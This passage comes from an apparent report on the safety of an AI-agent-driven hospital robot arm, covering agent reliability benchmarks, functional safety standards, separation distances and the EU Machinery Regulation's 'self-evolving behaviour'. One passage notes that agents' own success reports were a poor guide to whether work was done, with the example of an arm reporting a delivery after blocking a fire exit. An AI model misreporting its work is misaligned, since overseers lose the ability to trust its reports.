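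Memory and model updates break the assumptions more directly, because they may change how the arm responds even to a request from the original test. For similar reasons, an accident-free service record is weak evidence of safety. ISO warns designers not to presume that risk is low because there have been few or no accidents.

The manufacturer can at least use the arm's log to estimate how much of its work is new. A rule devised by I. J. Good and Alan Turing puts the chance that the next program is of a kind never seen before at roughly the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, divided by the number of programs run so far. If 400 kinds have occurred exactly once in 10,000 logged programs, the chance is about 4%. The estimate again assumes a steady mix of requests, and the manufacturer still has to decide which programs count as the same kind.

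### Repeating the same request

The arm may carry out a tester's request well once and still fail the next time, or fail when the nurse words the request slightly differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 18 language models. Its 544 questions are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in families of four, an original and three close variants with, for example, different names or a different layout. Each model answered every question six times. The paper used these results to calculate how likely a model was to get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

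The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if all 16 answers to it were right, they averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Small differences between models grew under this stricter measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

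If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get through 16 answers without a mistake only 61% of the time. The real figure is better because errors cluster on particular questions. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. If the tester includes the question, one try exposes an error that happens every time, but finding intermittent errors takes repeated tries.

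Testing only some of the variants in a group can also miss failures. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and solved the other three every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong or missing answers, while the other three questions together accounted for 11. A tester who had tried only those three would have had good reason to pass the whole group.

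Many of the errors would matter to a robot with cameras. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions, directions or paths and miscounted objects. Partly hidden objects, which are common in a hospital store, were a recurring cause. Letting the model reason for longer did little to reduce these errors. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its all-correct score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

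These scores do not show how often models fail on ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The models also had no tools and could not ask questions. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. No one answered the same question twice, so the study did not measure how consistent people are.

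Agents that act in several steps show wider gaps. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Each model tried every task 20 times, and the researchers reset the databases before each attempt. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

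The researchers checked the final state of the databases for wrong, missing or extra changes. Many failed attempts had ended normally after a series of valid actions, so an agent's own report or a log of its tool calls was a poor guide to whether it had done the job. The hospital arm could likewise report a successful delivery after putting the crate in front of the fire exit.

Some models are much steadier than others from run to run. In the tests for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 engineering problems in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three. The margins of error on their first-run scores overlapped, so one run would not have shown which model to trust. Steadiness can also depend on the task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, sorts some of its tasks into "go" and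 "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on the "go" tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on the "stop" tasks. A robot arm that fetches reliably may therefore be less reliable at recognising when it should not fetch.

An agent's results can vary between runs of the same test, and the amount of variation may itself change from one round of testing to the next. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents passed 24 tasks at least once in repeated runs but only 12 of them every time. The researchers tested one agent, based on Claude Sonnet, in two rounds with the same settings. Its results varied between runs on 25% of the 87 tasks in one round and on 46% of the 50 tasks in the other, which were drawn from the same 87.

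A manufacturer can plan for this. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, with more where results vary or mistakes would be serious, and minimum scores that testers set beforehand. Its measures apply fairly well to the arm. They include how consistently the agent responds to equivalent inputs, how often it attempts something prohibited, and how long it takes to return to a safe state after an error.

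These success rates can't be read as accident rates, because most failures would only mean that the gloves arrive late. They also come from few runs by the standards of safety engineering. If the arm carries out one request 20 times without a mistake, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about one time in seven. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 3 million runs of that one request without a mistake.

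## Safety functions that limit a machine whatever its program does

A safety engineer might accept that nobody can test all the arm's programs and still see no need for new rules, because nobody tests every program an ordinary industrial robot could run either. A car factory reprograms its welding robots for each new model, and a fence with a switch on the gate keeps the workers safe. Opening the gate cuts the power to the motors, whatever the robot is doing. On this view, an AI agent is one more source of programs, and the manufacturer should focus on the switch.

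The gate switch performs a safety function, meaning a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The hospital arm could have a similar one. A laser scanner in the base measures the distance to anything nearby, and a small safety controller applies the brakes if that distance falls below a limit. The language model runs on a different computer, which cannot delay or cancel the stop. The arm would therefore stop for the nurse whichever of the 78 trillion sequences it was running, and even if a random number generator replaced the model.

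*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory trial of a version of this. A robot with learned behaviour works inside a stop zone that safety software calculates separately. The zone consists of imaginary spheres around the parts of the arm. The spheres grow and shrink with the robot's speed, and the software recalculates them ten times a second. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions, a delay many factories would probably accept.

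### Failure rates for safety functions

The argument depends on a scanner, controller and brake that almost never fail. Machine makers show this by following functional safety standards. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 62061 adapts it to machinery. ISO 13849 sets similar requirements for machine controls and also covers hydraulic and pneumatic parts. Machine makers normally choose either IEC 62061 or ISO 13849.

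ISO 13849 and the IEC standards both grade a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves it unable to act. A scanner that stops the arm for no reason is a nuisance, but it has failed safely. ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and the IEC standards use safety integrity levels (SIL).

| Performance level | Corresponding SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
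|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 14 months |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which machinery standards do not use. The 2025 draft of its software part sets one dangerous failure per billion hours as the lowest rate that anyone may claim for a single system (IEC, 2025). *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives roughly the same rate for the most critical aircraft software.

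The performance level (PL) a robot's safety functions need depends partly on how much harm the robot can do. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. In the new edition, Class I covers robots with a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a top speed of 0.25 metres per second. Safety functions on these robots need only PL b. All other robots are Class II, and theirs need PL d. The hospital arm would almost certainly be Class II, because it has to exert about 78 newtons just to hold an 8-kilogram crate.

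PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, and testing a single arm for long enough to show such a rate would take 342 years. Engineers avoid this by calculating the rate from the known failure rates of the parts. Suppose one channel, consisting of a sensor, its logic and its brake circuit, fails dangerously four times in a million hours. Alone it reaches only PL b. The designer adds a second channel that can stop the arm by itself, and both channels test themselves every hour. The chance that both fail independently within the same hour is (4 × 10⁻⁶)², or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is negligible. However, a power surge or overheating could disable both channels at once. If 5% of failures have such a common cause, the rate is:

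0.05 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This simplified result falls within PL d. The full method also allows for faults that the self-tests miss.

Software needs different treatment because it doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is there from the first day, and a second copy of the program contains it too. IEC accepts that nobody can generally calculate the probability of such mistakes, so it prescribes development methods that get stricter with each level. These methods suit a short program that compares a distance with a limit, because reviewers can read every line and testers can run every branch.

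### A separation distance for the hospital arm

Suppose the manufacturer wants the arm to stop before it touches anyone. The technique is called speed and separation monitoring, and in the part of the standard on finished robot installations, ISO (2025) devotes a mandatory annex to the distance it requires. In simplified form:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + M

Here v_h is the speed of a person walking towards the robot, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, and v_r is the robot's speed. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is its braking distance. M is a margin for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach past the detection boundary before the sensor detects it.

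The arm drives at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It therefore needs another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. With a margin of 0.2 metres:

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.8 m |
| The robot moves before reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.1 m |
| The robot brakes | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.5) | 0.2 m |
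| Margin | | 0.2 m |
| Total | | 1.3 m |

If the scanner triggers the brakes whenever someone comes within 1.3 metres, the arm will have stopped by the time they reach it. The formula for this distance has no term for the program, so the distance stays the same whether the nurse asks for gloves, a crate or something nobody has ever requested.

The result depends on the assumptions, which designers have some freedom to choose. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a human speed of 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. That figure would reduce the arm's distance to 0.9 metres, and someone walking quickly through the store could reach the arm before it stopped.

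The calculation also uses a standard, ISO 10218, that covers only part of this machine. Its definition of an industrial environment includes warehouses with restricted public access, so a closed hospital store might qualify. But the standard excludes the healthcare of a person, places open to the public, and the driving hazards of a mobile platform that carries a robot arm. ISO's separate standard for industrial mobile robots is at the working-draft stage. If the machine delivers gloves to a ward, it is acting as a service robot, and a different standard covers those. The physics of stopping is the same in the store and on the ward, but the manufacturer cannot rely on ISO 10218 alone for the whole job.

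### Loads, tools and postures

The formula has no term for the program, but a program can change the formula's inputs. The arm may brake gently while holding a heavy crate out in front, because braking hard could tip it over. If it can decelerate at only 1.25 metres per second squared, half the original figure, it needs 0.8 seconds and 0.4 metres to stop. The separation distance then grows to 2.14 metres, so a scanner set to 1.3 metres reacts much too late. A long crate also extends the dangerous front edge beyond the gripper, closer to the nurse.

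*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a similar case for a robot in service, where wear, heat, payload and dirty sensors can alter the inputs. Weaker braking, a reaction 60 milliseconds slower and less certain sensing raise the required distance by 0.956 metres, to about 2.86 metres. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. A person 2 metres away, who was far enough away before these changes, is now about 0.86 metres too close.

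Manufacturers can deal with this problem by planning for the worst load and posture. The arm could keep its 1.3-metre distance even with the weaker braking if it never drove faster than about 0.58 metres per second, but it would then deliver everything more slowly, even a single box of gloves. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 offers a solution that slows the robot less often. Hartmann and colleagues list new safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance, so that it has to slow down only when its current movement would take too long to stop. The part on the robot itself (ISO, 2025) also mandates a method for measuring stopping time and distance.

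A robot's calculation of its stopping distance depends on what it is carrying. On many ordinary robots, the programmer enters the weight and the position of the tool's tip in the task program. If the hospital arm's agent writes that program, it may enter half a kilogram for an 8-kilogram crate because it mistakes the crate for an empty one. The stopping calculation will then be wrong even though the safety controller is working correctly. The manufacturer therefore has to prevent the agent from changing these settings, either by assuming the maximum load at all times or by weighing the load with a sensor that the agent can't override. ISO already has rules on protecting the settings of safety functions. Hartmann and colleagues mention checksums, which show whether anyone has altered a setting.

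With those precautions, the argument from protective limits works well for collisions. The manufacturer has to be careful and accept a somewhat slower robot, but doesn't have to list the robot's programs.

### Hazards in what the arm carries

A limit on force gives less protection once the arm picks something up. Power and force limiting, another technique in ISO 10218, lets a robot touch people as long as the contact is too gentle to injure them. A 50-newton push from the flat side of a glove box, spread over 100 square centimetres, produces a pressure of 0.5 newtons per square centimetre. If the gripper holds scissors instead, whose points might cover one square millimetre, the same push produces 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, with no change to the gripper's design or the force limit.

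Other objects can cause injuries that have nothing to do with contact with the robot. Suppose a nurse asks for saline and the arm brings a similar-looking infusion bag of potassium chloride, which can stop a patient's heart. The arm drives slowly, keeps its distance and hands over the bag gently. Every safety function works, but the patient is still in danger. The arm could also carry an open cup of hot tea above somebody's lap, or leave glass bottles in a stack that collapses an hour later. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it doesn't recognise the danger.

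ISO points out that similar robot installations can carry different risks because a small load, such as a hot metal bolt, can be harmful while a large one, such as a box of paper tissues, is harmless. The 2025 edition of its standard moves the emphasis from the robot system to the "robot application", which it defines as a machine that includes the workpieces and the task program. Only the whole application can be validated for work alongside people. The standard that contains the separation formula therefore treats the program as part of what has to be assessed. On a literal reading of the standard, each spoken request to the hospital arm could produce a new application that nobody has validated.

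ISO probably didn't intend that reading. It most likely had in mind a company that installs a robot for one job, chooses the load and checks the result once. The standard also excludes loads that are hazardous by nature, such as acids and molten metal, and the hazards of processing materials such as pharmaceuticals.

A forklift's protective limits do not stop it from carrying the wrong drum of chemicals. They are enough because a trained driver deals with everything they leave out, including choosing the drum and noticing that the stack is leaning. In the hospital store, the agent has taken over part of the driver's job, and the nurse may not be watching. The existing rules are therefore harder to defend there on the grounds that machine safety was never meant to prevent every bad delivery.

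Simple safety functions can still control some of these hazards. A barcode reader in the gripper could keep a drug drawer locked unless the code matches the order, and another function could stop the arm from lifting any cup without a lid. Engineers can specify and test these functions much as they would a gate switch, but they have to think of the hazard first. A barcode reader also can't detect whether a stack is stable or whether a patient needs the walking frame. That requires a system that can judge the agent's plan in its surroundings, a far more complicated task than measuring a distance.

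### Learned software inside the safety function

So far the learned software has stayed outside the safety functions, but manufacturers have a good reason to move it inside. A laser scanner can't easily tell a nurse from a trolley, so the arm stops for both. A camera with a trained neural network could tell them apart and prevent many needless stops, but then the nurse's safety would depend on the network.

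The required reliability is hard to achieve and even harder to prove. If people step into the arm's path ten times an hour, the network must miss fewer than one in 10 million entries to stay below one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 30 million entries without a miss, covering a realistic mix of clothing, lighting and posture.

A second channel helps less with trained networks than with relays. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with two inexpensive computer boards running in parallel. A language model turns written safety rules into conditions that the boards check. The researchers are aiming for PL d and for Category 3, a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. The second board protects against a hardware failure in the first, but if both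 run the same trained network, both may overlook a nurse crouching behind a crate. In the earlier calculation, only 5% of failures had a common cause, but for mistakes in a shared network the figure could be close to 100%.

The current edition of IEC 61508-3 (2010), the software part of the general standard, is narrower than the ban on AI in safety functions that engineers sometimes take it for. Its table of software design techniques includes AI for fault correction, meaning software that responds to a fault in the control system by correcting it. *AI at work* (2021) reports that this use is "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1 and "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. The same ratings apply to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself during operation to keep working after a fault. A developer can still use a technique rated "not recommended" by justifying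 it and getting the assessor to agree.

Specialists disagree about what these entries cover. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) counts repeated training as dynamic reconfiguration. It concludes that current standards forbid or strongly discourage both repeated training and safety requirements that are met only with a certain probability. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that a network built into the control system is a feature of the design, not a reaction to a fault. This reading is closer to what the table covers, but it doesn't help manufacturers much, because the other tables call for things like complete specifications and readable code, and a trained network has no line of code that defines what a nurse looks like.

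IEC 61508-3 applies only to safety-related software, so these entries do not cover the programs the agent composes for the hospital arm as long as the agent is not part of the safety functions. If the manufacturer let the agent choose the stopping distance for each trip, the agent would itself become safety-related software.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, think fixed tables of methods hardly suit machine learning. They propose that the manufacturer instead argue, with evidence, that the measures chosen for the particular system are sufficient. The machinery standards have the same difficulty. In *When Machines Learn* (2025), published by the testing company Intertek, an Intertek engineer writes that ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 "were not designed for non-deterministic logic" and expect behaviour that is defined,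 traceable and repeatable.

In the 2025 draft of the next edition of IEC 61508-3, IEC covers AI only by referring to outside guidance. The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, according to the project record for IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027. A draft scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, from the British standards body BSI, sorts software by how well existing methods can handle it. Class I is AI that developers can assess with existing functional safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no known adequate methods. The draft clearly includes class I, but its wording on classes II and III is incomplete. In a companion part, BSI accepts class II if the developer also meets the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440.

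The classes come from TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report that gives advice but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions placed around an AI system (such as the arm's laser scanner), and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. An annex considers which techniques in IEC 61508-3 work for AI components. TS 22440 is supposed to turn this advice into requirements for use alongside existing standards. Its third part, with worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026. A manufacturer who wants a neural network to stop the arm in 2027 will therefore have guidance but little settled practice to copy. EU law may also require an outside examiner.

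In the meantime, the manufacturer could let the network add precautions but never remove them. The scanner would always stop the arm at 1.3 metres, and the network could slow it down earlier for someone on crutches. If the network missed that person, the scanner would still protect them. But the arm would still stop for trolleys, so the manufacturer would not get the main benefit it wanted from the network.

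### Humanoid and legged robots

Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a machine, but it can make a two-legged robot fall on somebody. A humanoid has to keep its balance while it stops, so the software that controls its legs has to work throughout the stop. Developers often train that software instead of writing it by hand, and the safety function then has to include the learned part.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines a humanoid in a work cell with a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when a person breaks one. The minimum distance in millimetres from the curtain to the hazard is:

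S = K × T + C, where C = 8 × (d − 14)

K is the walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, T is the total stopping time and d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. For a 30-millimetre curtain and a stopping time of 1 second, S is 1,728 millimetres. Each extra half-second of stopping time adds 800 millimetres. For a humanoid, T depends on how its software keeps its balance and where its feet are in the stride when the signal arrives. The researchers therefore used the longest stopping time they measured, and they describe the result as a bounded distance, not a certified one. Because the robot can also walk towards the curtain, they restricted its route and speed. They chose sensors and controllers capable of PL e, the highest level, but don't claim any level for the complete robot.

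ISO has a committee draft under review for ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. BSI explains that the existing standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and the service-robot standard does not apply in industry. The new standard covers the robot, and a later part is to deal with its installation. Like ISO 10218, it excludes loads that are dangerous by nature.

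A humanoid that took over the arm's deliveries to the wards would probably count as a service robot. The revision of ISO 13482, the safety standard for service robots, is a final draft in the approval phase. ISO also has a working draft of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, and is preparing a standard on the data used to train and test humanoids.

*Robots humanoïdes* (2026), published in September by the trade site Le Fil Robotique, summarises a buyer's guide which found that none of five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots had yet been published, although the Machinery Regulation will apply from January. The guide advises companies to decide where a humanoid will work, what it will do and who will be near it before they talk to a manufacturer, because the same robot can fall under different standards on a production line and in a service job. That advice will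 be hard to follow for a buyer who wants a humanoid because it can do almost anything.

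## What EU machinery law says about self-evolving behaviour

From January, the Machinery Regulation will impose special requirements on any robot that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operates with varying levels of autonomy, whichever standard the robot falls under. The Regulation defines 38 terms in its main text and nine more in its annex on safety requirements, but not "self-evolving". The hospital arm's manufacturer therefore has to work out whether an arm that writes its own programs counts as self-evolving and, if so, what the Regulation requires.

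### Requirements for the control system

Most of the relevant rules are in the annex's section on control systems. Some apply only to self-evolving machines, and others apply to all machines.

| What the manufacturer must ensure | Machines covered |
|---|---|
| The machine performs no actions beyond its "defined task and movement space" | Self-evolving |
| Software-based safety systems can record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for one year | Self-evolving |
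| It is possible at all times to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety | Self-evolving |
| Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard | All |
| Errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations | All |
| No moving part, and nothing the machine is holding, falls or flies off | All |

The manufacturer can define the movement space fairly easily, for example by storing a map in the safety controller and stopping the base at the edge, but the task is harder to define. If the instructions describe it as "fetching, moving and storing supplies on request", carrying gloves on a crate is part of the task, so this rule does not forbid it. Putting a patient's walking frame in the storeroom may break the rule, because a walking frame is not a supply. If the manufacturer had written "objects" instead of "supplies",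 moving the frame would be allowed. But the broader task would also broaden the intended use, so the manufacturer would have to assess the risks of moving walking frames.

The duty to record decisions covers only safety systems. If the scanner's software stops the arm, the arm must be able to record how the software reached that decision. The planning agent is not a safety system, so this rule does not require the manufacturer to keep the nurse's words, the camera images or the program, even if the arm counts as self-evolving. Someone investigating the fallen gloves could find a year of scanner decisions but no records about the tray. The data serves only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. Mahler notes that other laws might require its disclosure for other purposes, such as deciding liability for an accident.

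Every machine must also keep a log of interventions and of any safety software uploaded after the sale, for five years after the upload. This log would not help the investigator either, because the arm does not upload anything when it writes a program.

The Regulation does not explain what it means to "correct" a machine. If the arm has saved a wrong note, someone can delete it, but a trained model has no single line to fix, so the manufacturer needs some way to retrain it, replace it or restrict what it can do. If another company hosts the model, the manufacturer may be unable to change it, and would then need a second model or a simpler mode to fall back on.

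The ban on changing settings appears twice. One version could mean that nobody may alter settings the machine has generated. The other has an extra comma, which makes clear that the ban covers changes made by the machine or its operators, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". An agent makes such a change when it enters half a kilogram as the weight of an 8-kilogram crate and so gets the stopping calculation wrong.

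It is less clear whether a new motion program changes the arm's "rules". If it does, the manufacturer must prevent every program that could lead to a hazardous situation. The requirement on errors in the control logic is almost as demanding, and it applies whether or not the arm is self-evolving. Under the Regulation, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet the objective of either requirement fully, the design must come as close to it as possible.

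The law is therefore relevant to the tray. A crate that falls from the gripper clearly breaks the rule on held objects, and an authority could reasonably apply the same rule to gloves that slide off the crate. But the manufacturer has no way to show, before the sale, that none of the arm's future programs will let either happen.

### Announcing a plan and confirming it

An ergonomics requirement might have helped with the tray. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to its operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why". Before setting off, the arm could announce that it will carry the gloves on the crate to save a trip, and the nurse could tell it not to. The explanation would come from the same model as the plan, so it would probably leave out any danger the model had missed, though the nurse might still notice it.

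This duty covers only operators, whom the Regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The nurse who makes the request is presumably an operator, but a patient looking for a walking frame is not. The machine must also respond to people in general "adequately and appropriately". Mahler suggests that robots may need to distinguish further roles, such as patients and family members. Mahler also points out that the manufacturer has to consider psychological stress as well as injuries, since a tall robot, for example, could intimidate patients or children.

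A rule on control devices, which applies to every machine, comes closer to a real check. If one device can trigger several different actions, the machine must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, require confirmation. The drafters were probably thinking of multi-purpose buttons, but a microphone that accepts any request is an extreme case of such a device. If the rule covers voice control, the arm's manufacturer must decide when confirmation is necessary. Requiring it for every task would weaken the check, because a nurse who has to approve every box of gloves will soon approve plans without listening to them.

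### Tasks and spaces that users choose

Mahler objects to the "defined task and movement space" mainly because the manufacturer often does not define it. The user typically decides what a robot should do and where, and may change both from day to day. A software update or a new robotic hand can also extend the robot's abilities. In the hospital, the manager might add a second corridor to the map, while the nurses set a new task with each request. Mahler concludes that the limits will have to be adaptable, and expects future standards to specify how.

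The manufacturer could set outer limits and let users choose within them. The hospital could draw any map that stays on level, dry floors, and staff could ask for anything not on a list of prohibited items, such as medicines and walking frames. The map limit works well because ordinary software can compare the arm's position with a boundary. The list is harder to enforce because the arm has to recognise a walking frame, perhaps one folded up behind a trolley, so its compliance with the law would depend partly on how well it recognises objects.

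Other requirements cover autonomous mobile machinery, whether or not its behaviour evolves. Mahler explains that such a machine must either stay in a specified zone or be able to detect obstacles, depending on the risk assessment. It must also let a human supervisor stop it, start it or move it to a safe state remotely, though the Regulation does not specify how to staff this supervision. In Mahler's hospital example, transport robots could stay in the pharmacy or laboratory wings, where trained staff know how to work around them, while robots in public corridors would need to detect people. The arm's manufacturer could prevent most collisions by following this advice, but the arm could still leave a crate in front of a fire exit inside its permitted zone.

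### What counts as self-evolving

The recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its aims, give some evidence of what the legislators meant. They date from April 2023, when the European Parliament amended and adopted the European Commission's proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, accepted that text unchanged a month later, according to the European Parliament's *Revision of the Machinery Directive (REFIT)*. One recital states that the Regulation's concepts should be defined "as precisely as possible".

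On the narrowest reading, only learning in deployment counts as self-evolving behaviour. The word "evolving" suggests a change over time, and the rule on settings mentions a "learning phase". Recital 12 describes advanced machines that work on defined tasks in structured environments but can "learn to perform new actions". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour if they are foreseeable at the time of sale. Recital 32 adds foreseen software updates. On this reading, a robot arm that retrains its gripping model every night would clearly be self-evolving, but one with a fixed model would not be, however many programs it writes. Mahler's reading is similar, inferring that machine learning probably drives the evolution and often using "self-learning" for the same idea.

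A much wider reading would include any trained model. Recital 54 justifies stricter treatment by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a neural network that the manufacturer trains and then freezes also depends on data and is just as opaque. Recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the compulsory outside check, but describes that software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense, so it is not clear whether the exemption covers it. The main argument against the wide reading is that the list of products needing an outside check refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". If all machine learning were self-evolving, the list would not need to mention self-evolving behaviour separately.

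Intertek (2025) also notes that the Regulation contains no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour. Its *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* favours a "capability-based approach" that depends on whether a system is inherently adaptable. Under this approach, a pre-trained model that adapts its behaviour during operation may count as self-evolving, even if it never learns after the sale. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain business if more products needed an outside check. Its reading may still be right, but no authority has endorsed it.

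Intertek's test could also cover runtime composition. The Regulation refers to self-evolving "behaviour or logic", and a new program is fairly plainly new logic. It also produces behaviour that the original assessment did not cover, which seems to be the problem that worried the legislators. However, recital 12 lists "problem solving" and "learning" as separate developments. If the arm deletes each program after use, nothing has evolved, and the arm starts the same request again with the same abilities.

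That objection is weaker if the arm has memory. If it saves a successful program as a 21st skill and builds later programs on it, the arm has learned to perform a new action, although its model file is unchanged. An assessor could reasonably call this arm self-evolving even on the narrowest reading.

| Part of the hospital arm | Learning only | Any trained model | Learning and runtime composition |
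|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping model that retrains every night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planner with a fixed model that saves programs | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Planner with a fixed model and no memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed neural network that detects people | No | Yes | No |
| Laser scanner with hand-written software | No | No | No |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, contains a small clue to the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase from 2023. Its list of AI technologies has one code for systems that "learn from their environment" and another for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", so by 2026 the legislators regarded learning systems and AI agents as different things. But the list only describes which systems an assessment body is competent to examine under the AI Act, and it has no code for machinery, so it can't settle what the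 earlier phrase means.

Going by the wording of the Machinery Regulation, "self-evolving behaviour" seems most likely to mean learning in deployment, including lasting memory. The wider readings fit the regulation's purpose better, because an unassessed program can injure someone whether or not the robot arm saves it afterwards.

The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide that may take a position on self-evolving behaviour. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by a company that sells CE-marking software, reports that the Commission's expert group on machinery approved four chapters on 5 November 2026. They cover cybersecurity and the safety of control systems, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The chapter on control systems explains the rules on withstanding attacks and logging software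 versions, but not the special rules for self-evolving machines. The expert group had made AI a priority in April, but in October the guide's editors had still not agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions. The complete guide is due by the end of 2026, which would leave manufacturers a few weeks at most to read it.

### When an outside examiner must look

The lack of a definition for "self-evolving behaviour" matters most in Part A of the Regulation's list, where a notified body is compulsory. Two of Part A's six categories concern such behaviour. One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. In both cases, the system must use machine learning and ensure a safety function.

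These conditions exclude the planning agent on any reading of "self-evolving", as long as it performs no safety function. If the arm had a camera system that learned to recognise people and triggered the brakes, a notified body would have to examine the arm, but for built-in systems the requirement applies "in respect only of those systems". The examiner would test whether the camera system detects a nurse behind a crate, but would not need to assess what else the arm might do with the crate.

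According to recital 54, if a supplier has already had a learned safety component examined and sold it separately, a manufacturer that builds it into a robot arm does not need to have it examined again just for that reason.

A manufacturer can avoid the outside examiner by using a laser scanner with ordinary software. It could also use a frozen neural network and rely on the narrow reading of an undefined term. If an authority or a court later rejected that reading, every arm it had sold with the network would lack a compulsory assessment.

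### Moving AI rules into machinery law

The AI Act's first annex lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products under Section A. For products under Section B, such as vehicles and aircraft, the EU has to add corresponding requirements to each sector's own law. The Digital Omnibus, adopted on 8 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

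The Commission must now add the requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. They must also provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

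Until the EU has machinery standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that follows them will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus also lets member states permit tests of such systems in real conditions before sale, under national rules that they must first notify to the Commission. A manufacturer might use these tests to find out what nurses ask a robot arm to do.

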